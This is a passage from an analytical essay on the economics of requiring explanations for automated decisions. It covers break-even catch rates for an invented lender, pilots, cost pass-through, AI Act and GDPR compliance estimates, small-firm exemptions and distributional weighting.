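The first term in the square brackets is the harm avoided when someone catches an error. The next three are the harm from extra errors, the harm from wrongful overrides and the cost of the explanations themselves. Setting the whole expression to zero and solving for *d* gives the catch rate at which the duty breaks even:

*d* = [*aH* + (1 − *e* − *a*)*fK* + *sv* + *F*/*N*] / [(*e* + *a*)*H*]

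The lender spends €10,000 on 1,000 explanations and €20,000 on fixed costs. Its 500 errors do €1 million of harm, so if explanations add no errors and cause no wrongful overrides, they have to prevent 3% of that harm, or 15 errors, to cover their €30,000 cost.

| Case | Costs to cover | Harm from all errors | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides, no added errors | €30,000 | €1,000,000 | 3% |
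| *f* = 1% | €220,000 | €1,000,000 | 22% |
| *f* = 1% and *a* = 0.5 points | €319,000 | €1,100,000 | 29% |
| Only 100 decisions, no overrides or added errors | €20,100 | €10,000 | 201% |

If *f* rises to 1%, the lender overturns 95 correct decisions, which does €190,000 of harm, more than six times the cost of the explanations. Raising the error rate by half a percentage point adds another €100,000. The American insurance appeals suggest that a catch rate of 3% is plausible but 22% is not.

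The lender with 100 decisions a year can't break even at any catch rate. It makes five errors a year, so catching all of them would save €10,000 and cost €20,100. The same is true of any lender with these costs that makes fewer than about 200 decisions a year. If the lender with 100 decisions shared an explanation tool with 39 others, it would pay €500 a year for the tool instead of €20,000 and would need to catch only 6% of its errors to break even.

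The formula can also produce a requirement that is impossible to meet if the analyst doesn't check how the inputs fit together. This lender explains a tenth of its decisions. If errors are no more common among those than among the rest, only 50 of the 500 errors come with an explanation, so the catch rate can't exceed 10%. Reaching 3% means catching 15 of the 50. Reaching 22% would be impossible unless people with a mistake in their file were much more likely to ask for an explanation. If the lender explained every decision, the required rate in the first case would rise from 3% to 12%, but the highest possible rate would rise from 10% to 100%.

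A similar check applies to overrides. If the lender reconsiders only decisions it has explained, 95 wrongful overrides are 10% of the correct decisions among them, which suggests very careless reviewers. A 1% rate across all decisions seems more likely where staff see explanations for every case. In that setting *f* can also be negative, since explanations reduced wrongful overrides in the chatbot experiment. If *f* were −1%, the duty would bring a gain of €190,000 and could pay for itself even if staff missed 80 more errors.

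Higher stakes help less than one might expect. The table shows the catch rate needed when errors and wrongful overrides do equal harm:

| Harm from each mistake | No wrongful overrides | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| €200 | 30% | 49% |
| €2,000 | 3% | 22% |
| €20,000 | 0.3% | 19.3% |

As the stakes rise, the cost of the paperwork becomes negligible, but the harm from overrides grows as fast as the harm from errors, so the required rate never falls below 19%. A legislator who says that lives are at stake has therefore answered the objection about cost, but not the objection that explanations might mislead people.

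The same method works for benefits other than caught errors. Suppose explanations catch 2% of errors and cause no correct decisions to be overturned. The duty's costs then exceed the benefit from caught errors by €10,000. The lender sends 1,000 explanations, so the duty breaks even if recipients value being told at €10 each. If explanations catch no errors and still cause no correct decisions to be overturned, the break-even value is €30. An official might reasonably accept either value. If explanations catch 10% of errors but cause 1% of correct decisions to be overturned, the break-even value rises to €120, which is a lot to assume people would value a letter at.

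### Errors with a shared cause

Many errors share a cause, but the formula counts them one at a time, as though each had its own. In Arkansas, one lawsuit over an algorithm for home care exposed mistakes that affected hundreds of people.

Suppose 300 of the lender's 500 errors come from a single fault in its model, and 200 from unrelated mistakes in people's files. Each affected person has a 1% chance of noticing the error and getting it corrected. If each correction fixes only that person's error, explanations catch five errors on average, a third of what the lender needs to break even. But the chance that at least one of the 300 people affected by the fault gets a correction is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If the lender then always found the fault and corrected all 300 decisions, explanations would correct about 287 errors on average, a catch rate of 57%.

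No lender is that diligent, so suppose only one successful complaint in ten led to the fault. The chance of finding it would be 26%, and the catch rate would be about 16%, still more than five times what the lender needs. What the lender does with complaints may therefore affect the result more than how many people complain. Requiring lenders to look for similar cases whenever a complaint succeeds could be more useful than requiring a better letter.

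Shared causes can also make explanations less useful. If the fault doesn't show up in the explanations, all 300 people will miss it. A misleading explanation method may lead every nurse who uses it to accept the same kind of error, and if several hospitals buy the method, they will all make that mistake at once. An average catch rate of 16% could therefore mean that explanations help people catch nearly every error in some years and almost none in others. Net benefit averages these years together, which is acceptable for mistakes that lenders can refund but less acceptable for mistakes that kill patients.

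### Rare disasters

Averages are even less informative about harm that is very large and very unlikely. Suppose a benefits agency is deciding whether to pay €1 million a year for thorough documentation and outside inspection of its fraud-detection system. A failure like Michigan's, with thousands of false accusations, would do €500 million of harm.

The duty breaks even if it reduces the yearly chance of such a failure by 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500. Whether it can do so depends on how likely the failure was to begin with:

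| Yearly chance of disaster without the duty | Expected harm per year | Reduction needed | Chance of 20 years without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | €10 million | 10% | 67% |
| 1 in 200 | €2.5 million | 40% | 90% |
| 1 in 2,000 | €0.25 million | Impossible | 99% |

As the last column shows, an agency that has gone 20 years without a disaster has learned little about which row it is in. AI systems change so often that it won't have 20 years of comparable records anyway. It could narrow the range somewhat by looking at near misses, running tests with planted faults, or finding out how often similar agencies have failed.

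For the largest disasters, even the expected harm may have no stable value. In work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the probability of ever-worse outcomes falls slowly enough, the expected loss can grow without limit. The result of the analysis then depends on the worst outcome the analyst includes. It also depends heavily on the discount rate. Harm of €1 billion in 50 years has a present value of €372 million at 2% and €34 million at 7%.

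If governments literally prepared for the worst case whatever its probability, as some writers conclude they should, they could justify almost any cost, because someone can always describe a worse case. They could also justify opposite policies, because making a hospital give up an accurate model could kill people too. Break-even analysis at least shows what each side has to believe. In the example, a supporter has to believe that documentation and inspection prevent one disaster every 500 years. That seems credible if inspectors can examine the system and its data, but much less credible if they only read a manual.

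American law doesn't require agencies to be more precise than the evidence allows. Courts can strike down a rule as arbitrary, but they generally expect the agency to give reasons for its choices, not to quantify every benefit. Sunstein has suggested that courts would uphold even a $600 million rule to prevent a financial crisis if the agency explained why it couldn't quantify the benefit.

### Whether break-even analysis only moves the guess

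An official still has to decide whether explanations catch 3% of errors. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, two law professors at the University of Chicago, made this objection in a 2016 article on unquantified benefits. The break-even figure doesn't help an official who has no idea how large the benefit is, because she can't say whether the benefit exceeds it. If she does have some idea, they argue, she should state it as an estimate, however rough, so that others can criticise and improve it.

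Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, is the method's best-known defender. He accepts that analysts often can't put a value on a benefit, but thinks they often know enough to say whether it is above or below some limit. For example, they can conclude that a wheelchair user's dignity is worth more than 5 cents a visit without knowing its exact value. Officials can also compare the break-even figure with values they have already accepted elsewhere. OMB treats the figure as one aid among several, whereas Sunstein would use it to decide most cases in which the benefits can't be fully quantified.

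Each argument applies to the lender at different required catch rates. At a required rate of 3% or 201%, Sunstein is right that an estimate is unnecessary or nearly so. If the required rate were 8%, Masur and Posner would be right, because plausible catch rates run from almost nothing to about 10%, and an official who said "probably enough" would be guessing without admitting it.

A less obvious mistake is to judge the duty by the most likely catch rate instead of the average of the possible rates. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80% chance that explanations catch 1% of errors and a 20% chance that they catch 20%. If asked whether they will reach 3%, she would say probably not and reject the duty. But the average is 4.8%, so the duty's expected net benefit is €18,000 a year. To calculate that average, she has to write down the estimates that Masur and Posner ask for.

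The method does, then, move the guess from what transparency is worth, which no study could answer, to whether explanations lead people to catch 3% of errors, which a study could test. That is useful even if nobody knows the answer yet, provided that the €2,000 figure for *H* and the 5% error rate get the same scrutiny. Otherwise, an official who wants the duty could raise *H* to €20,000 and announce that explanations need to help people catch only three errors in a thousand. The obvious remedy is to publish the break-even rate for several values of *H*, along with the official's own estimate of *d* and the reasons for it.

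### Paying for better evidence

When the required catch rate falls within the plausible range, a ministry can try the duty on a small scale first. Suppose the country has 100 lenders like the one in the example, and the catch rate is equally likely to be 1% or 8%. The duty loses €20,000 a year per lender at 1% and gains €50,000 at 8%. The average is a gain of €15,000, so a ministry that had to decide today should impose the duty on all the lenders.

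A one-year pilot with five lenders would delay the duty for the other 95, at an expected cost of €1.4 million. But the pilot has a 50% chance of revealing a catch rate of 1%, in which case dropping the duty would save €2 million a year, so the information is worth €1 million a year on average. If the pilot costs €0.3 million to run, the expected savings would cover both costs within two years of its end.

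More than half of that €0.3 million might be spent on finding errors. To measure the share of errors people catch, the ministry must also count the ones nobody noticed, so someone has to recheck a random sample of files. At half an hour per file and €32 an hour, rechecking 10,000 files costs €160,000 and turns up about 500 errors. That is enough to distinguish a catch rate of 1% from one of 8%, but not 2% from 3%. A pilot should also count wrongful overrides, which matter more than paperwork in the example. Nobody will complain about the ones that favour the applicant.

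A phased duty produces evidence while already covering some people. The ministry could start with the largest lenders, whose fixed costs are spread over the most decisions, and extend the duty only if the results justify it. With 100,000 decisions a year, the example lender would need a catch rate of only 1.2%. The law could also expire after five years unless the legislature renews it. Those who want to keep it would then have to produce evidence for it, so someone would need to collect that evidence while the law is in force.

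The choice between imposing the duty now and piloting it first depends partly on which harms can be undone. If a lender spends €200,000 replacing its model and the ministry repeals the duty a year later, the lender can't recover the money, which favours a pilot. But some people may lose their homes if a benefits agency wrongly accuses them of fraud while a pilot runs elsewhere, which favours imposing the duty first and relaxing it later. A ministry can reduce both risks by immediately requiring letters that explain decisions plainly and postponing anything that would force companies to replace their models.

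The results are worth more if other governments can use them. Robinson proposes a central repository of completed regulatory analyses, so that analysts don't have to start from scratch each time. If one ministry measured a catch rate for loan refusals, it would save the next ministry €0.3 million and a year's delay, but neither would have much reason to pay for a study that mainly helped the other.

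## Who bears the cost

A pilot could measure what lenders spend on explanations, but lenders may pass that cost on by charging borrowers more or paying their staff less, or absorb it through lower profits. Economists call the final division of a cost its incidence, and it often differs from the division written into the law.

### How costs reach prices

Pass-through is the share of a new cost that a company recovers by raising its prices. Suppose a company sells hiring software and has no rivals. Each customer costs it €40 a month to serve, and every €1 it adds to the monthly price loses it one customer. Its most profitable price is €120, which brings 80 customers and a profit of 80 × (€120 − €40) = €6,400. Now a law requires explanations that cost €20 a month per customer. The most profitable price rises by only €10, to €130, because a higher one would drive away too many buyers, so pass-through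 is 50%. The company keeps 70 customers, and its profit falls to 70 × (€130 − €60) = €4,900.

The explanations cost €1,400, but the company loses €1,500 and its remaining customers pay €700 more, for a total of €2,200. The €800 difference is the profit the company used to make on the ten customers who left.

If the law instead required documentation at a fixed cost of €1,400, the most profitable price would stay at €120, and the owners would bear the whole cost. Documentation duties may therefore raise prices less at first than duties to explain each decision. Over several years, companies that can't cover the fixed cost leave the market, and the remaining companies can charge more.

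How much of the cost customers bear depends on competition. If many similar companies sell hiring software at prices that barely cover their costs, and all of them face the extra €20, prices have to rise by nearly €20. If only one company faces it, its customers can easily switch to a competitor, so it has to absorb most of the cost.

A small lender may be unable to pass on all its compliance costs even when the law treats all lenders alike. A large lender might spend €2 per decision on documentation, while a small lender that has to write the same documents might spend €100 because it makes fewer decisions. If competition from large lenders limits what any lender can recover to €2 per decision, the small lender absorbs the other €98. A benefits office doesn't charge for its decisions, so either taxpayers cover its costs or claimants wait longer while staff write explanations.

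### Three official guesses

The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which produced the €3,627 estimate for providing information, assumes that developers, deployers and end users would ultimately share compliance costs equally. It cites no evidence for this. It describes sharing as fair in a sufficiently competitive market, but competition doesn't generally produce equal shares. For each group to bear a third, developers would have to pass on two-thirds of their costs, and deployers half of the costs passed to them. Those proportions are unlikely to hold both for software built for one hospital and for a hiring tool with twenty competitors.

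The assumption affected the estimates of which industries would pay. CEPS and its partners divided the total among industries according to their size and use of AI, not according to who develops the systems. They estimated that if the rules had covered every AI system, real estate would have paid €1.14 billion in 2025 and the IT industry €339 million. The IT figure is lower partly because they expected IT companies to avoid half their costs. Their table has no row for consumers, so the third that end users supposedly pay appears as a cost to industry.

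The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act called it economically irrelevant whether the developer or the user (its word for the deployer) was charged, because the developer's costs "will eventually be passed on to the user".

Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), written for the British government, found no research on how much of their costs AI firms pass on to customers, or even on pass-through for high-tech products in general. It assumed pass-through of 50%, which was within the wide range of estimates for other markets.

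Applied to the €3,627, the three assumptions give:

| Source | Developer pays | Deployer and its customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| CEPS and its partners | €1,209 | €2,418 |
| European Commission | €0 | €3,627 |
| Frontier Economics | €1,814 | €1,814 |

Researchers could get better evidence once the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. They could compare the prices of software that grades students, which the rules cover, with those of school timetabling software, which they don't.

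### Costs charged to deployers

The Commission's total of €100 million to €500 million excludes the €5,000 to €8,000 a year that deployers would spend on overseeing each system, about a tenth of one person's working time. It left this cost out because the law imposes it on deployers, which is hard to reconcile with its own view that it doesn't matter whom the law charges because costs are passed on.

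The Commission's forecast of €65 billion in AI investment, at €170,000 per system, implies about 382,000 systems. If 5% to 15% of them are high-risk, the omitted oversight would cost roughly €96 million to €459 million a year, which would nearly double the total. The added cost could be smaller, because some deployers would oversee their systems anyway. It could also be larger, because the calculation assumes one deployer per system. If 50 employers buy the same hiring tool and each spends €5,000 a year on oversight, overseeing that one system costs €250,000 a year.

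Deployers also have to answer requests for explanations under Article 86, and the estimates don't cover that work. A small employer that bought its hiring tool may have to ask the provider why the tool ranked an applicant low. The provider could charge for the answer unless the contract prevents it.

### Small companies

The European Commission compared its estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system with the value that companies add in a year, which is roughly their sales minus what they buy from other companies:

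| Type of company | Average value added | Cost of one system as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten employees | €69,000 | 9–10% |
| All small and medium-sized | €174,000 | 3.4–4.0% |
| Large | €71.6 million | About 0.01% |

A large company may have many more systems, but even 100 of them would cost it only about 1% of its value added. The burden on a small company's profits is greater than the table suggests, because wages also come out of value added. But the average small company is a poor stand-in for one that sells AI systems for €170,000 each, because the average includes businesses such as cafés and hairdressers.

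The Commission also expected small companies to benefit more from the Act, since customers who have never heard of them would be reassured that they follow the rules. It offered these companies free advice and testing facilities, but acknowledged that this wouldn't completely offset the costs.

Frontier Economics modelled which British AI developers would leave the market under rules resembling the AI Act. It assumed that a company passes half its compliance cost on to customers and closes if the other half exceeds 10% of its revenue, its assumed profit margin. The figures in its report annexes imply the following for companies with high-risk systems:

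| Company size | Compliance cost | Average revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share of companies that leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | £67,812 | £1.8m | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Medium | £169,531 | £7.8m | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Large | £282,517 | £68m | 0.4% | 1.0% |

This estimate of departures assumes that revenues are spread evenly within each size group. Frontier Economics thinks it more likely that most companies are near the bottom of their group, in which case more would leave.

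Explanation accounts for little of the cost, most of which comes from checking and certifying that products comply. The consultancy put the cost of providing information at £1,720 per product, which is half of CEPS's 6,800 minutes valued at a British wage of £30.35 an hour. If that were the only requirement, a small company with two products would close only if its revenue were below £17,200, and about 0.5% of small companies would leave the market. But the £1,720, like the European figure behind it, excludes the cost of any redesign needed to make a system explainable.

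At the other end of the market, compliance is a small expense relative to investment. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with rules the European Parliament had proposed would cost developers of general-purpose models 1.34% of the investment in a €61 million model and 0.07% of the investment in a €2 billion model. The larger model requires 33 times the investment, but its compliance cost is only about 1.7 times as high, at roughly €1.4 million compared with €0.8 million.

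The Future Society, a nonprofit, was arguing for stricter rules, and the Parliament's text did not become law in that form. However, the nonprofit's cost estimate used mostly cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and five additional full-time staff for at least three months. The estimate includes safety testing and documentation but not explanations of individual decisions. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on one of these models would have its own compliance costs, without billions in investment to cover them.

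### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR offers some evidence of the actual cost to companies, although explanation was only a small part of what it required. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) used records from 276,638 companies outside the EU to compare those in industries that sold more to European consumers with those in industries that sold less, before and after the law took effect in 2018. Profits fell by 2.1% at the technology companies most exposed to the law, while their sales didn't change. The effect faded after about a year, which suggests that most of the cost was a one-off.

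The fall in profits suggests that owners bore part of the cost. Companies that relied on technology from Europe also became less profitable, and Frey and Presidente infer that European suppliers passed some of their costs on to them. Pass-through thus seems to have been partial, though the study can't show how large it was.

When the researchers measured size by number of employees, the loss was about two percentage points greater for small companies. When they used total assets, small companies showed a loss and large companies showed no clear loss. When they used sales, there was no difference. Their data include relatively few small companies, and they don't claim to have proved that the GDPR caused the losses. The estimate has also changed considerably. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), an earlier draft, put the fall in profits at 8% across all exposed companies.

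A law can also help large companies by changing whom their customers trust. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of such suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. A hospital worried about its explanation duties might likewise choose a well-known supplier over a start-up with an equally good product.

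### Exemptions

The Commission decided in 2021 not to exempt small companies, although an exemption is the simplest way to protect them, because a small software company can affect millions of people. For example, a company with five employees might sell a hiring tool to 200 employers who each use it on 500 applicants a year, or 100,000 people in total. A manufacturer with 10,000 employees might use its own tool on only 2,000. An exemption based on staff numbers would exempt the software company even though its tool affects far more people.

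The AI Act gives small companies the same basic duties as large ones, but with less paperwork and lower maximum fines. This year's amendments went further. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* lists simpler obligations for smaller organisations among the main changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mostly gained time. Article 86 has no exemption for small deployers.

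Colorado's repealed 2024 law would have excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from impact assessments, but not from notifying consumers. The exemption makes sense if assessments are a fixed cost, which weighs most on small companies. California's privacy law, which includes its rules on automated decisions, covers businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million and smaller ones that buy, sell or share the personal data of at least 100,000 people or households. The data threshold comes closer to measuring how many people a business affects, though a small business that uses such data without buying, selling or sharing it can still fall outside the law.

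Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it, and exempt companies can undercut their rivals. A government could avoid both problems by paying for shared tools or testing, but taxpayers would then bear the cost. Singapore funds such support for small companies, according to participants in a workshop held by CEPS and its partners.

### The people affected

Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, found that most studies of the GDPR document harm to companies, while the effect on consumers is much harder to measure. The same is probably true of explanation duties. The Commission's definition of administrative burdens includes costs to citizens, but its estimates for the AI Act cover only suppliers, users and public authorities.

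Applicants spend time using explanations. In the invented country, suppose half of the 100,000 refused applicants spend ten minutes reading their letters. That is about 8,300 hours, worth €167,000 at €20 an hour. If 600 people complain and spend three hours each, their time is worth another €36,000. The duty's benefits were €0.6 million and its cost to lenders was €0.5 million, so including about €0.2 million for applicants' time turns a net benefit of €0.1 million into a net loss of €0.1 million. But reading the letter is optional, and people who choose to read it may think that knowing why they were refused is worth ten minutes, a benefit that the €0.6 million doesn't include.

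Using an explanation also takes skill. Suppose that well-educated applicants and everyone else each suffer 1,500 of the 3,000 mistakes, but the well-educated get 15% of theirs corrected and the others only 5%. Three-quarters of the 300 corrections then go to the well-educated. Free advisers could narrow the gap, as could a rule requiring lenders to look for similar mistakes whenever a complaint succeeds. These measures would shift work from applicants to advisers and lenders.

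The duty to explain may harm some loan applicants. Suppose weaker models cause 400 more mistakes a year, and half of these are refusals of people who would have repaid. Each of those 200 people loses about €2,000 and is unlikely to find out. The lender's letter may accurately tell them that their debts were too high for the simpler model, but it will not mention that a better model would have approved them.

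These people might not be poorer or more disadvantaged than average. In Blattner and colleagues' credit data, the simple models produced smaller racial gaps in approval rates than the complex model without oversight.

Without a duty to explain, the people affected by uncorrected mistakes bear the cost. At €2,000 each, the 3,000 mistakes cost them €6 million a year, twelve times what lenders would spend on explanations. This cost is easy to overlook because it is part of the baseline and no company has to budget for it. The duty would remove only a tenth of it, since 2,700 mistakes would remain.

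### Giving more weight to poorer people

A standard cost-benefit analysis counts a euro the same whoever gains or loses it. Some analysts instead use distributional weights, because an extra euro usually matters more to someone who has less. A common formula is

weight = (*m*/*y*)^*η*

where *m* is the median income, *y* is the income of the person who gains or loses, and *η* sets how quickly the value of an extra euro falls as income rises. If *η* is 0, everyone's euro counts the same. If it is 1, a euro counts twice as much for someone with half the income. The American guidance of 2023, since revoked, used 1.4.

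Suppose the median income is €30,000 and the refused applicants earn €20,000, so each euro they gain or lose has a weight of 1.5^1.4 = 1.76. They gain €0.6 million from corrections (assuming the banks keep none of it) and lose €0.2 million in time. The net gain of €0.4 million counts as €0.71 million. The rest depends on who finally pays the €0.5 million:

| Who pays | Income | Weight | Unweighted net benefit | Weighted net benefit |
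|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders' owners | €80,000 | 0.25 | −€0.1m | €0.58m |
| Typical borrowers | €40,000 | 0.67 | −€0.1m | €0.37m |
| Borrowers as poor as the applicants | €20,000 | 1.76 | −€0.1m | −€0.18m |

Whether the duty passes a weighted test depends on how much of the cost firms pass on, which doesn't change the unweighted total, and on applicants' skill. If three-quarters of the €0.6 million went to well-educated applicants who earn €40,000, its weighted value would be €0.57 million instead of €1.06 million.

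Critics object that weights can justify wasteful rules. With *η* at 1.4, a euro counts about seven times as much for someone on €20,000 as for someone on €80,000, so a rule that cost the richer person €6 and gave the poorer one €1 would pass. A tax could move the money with much less loss. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that legal rules should aim at efficiency and leave redistribution to the income tax. Officials would also have to choose *η*, and could choose a value that gave the result they wanted.

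Supporters of distributional weights reply that the tax change may never happen, and that leaving the weights out isn't neutral. If analysts value explanations by what people would pay for them, a rich applicant's wish to know why a bank refused her counts for more than a poor applicant's, because she can afford to pay more. A tax credit for people on low incomes also can't be targeted at the woman whose file contains the wrong salary.

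The value of *η* often matters less than the critics suggest. The duty passes at any value above about 0.3 if typical borrowers pay, but fails at every value if the borrowers who pay are as poor as the applicants. The ministry could therefore publish the unweighted and weighted results, along with the incomes used to calculate them, and concentrate on finding out who pays. Lenders already collect applicants' incomes, so the ministry could at least check whether the people who get mistakes corrected are poorer than the borrowers who pay for the letters.
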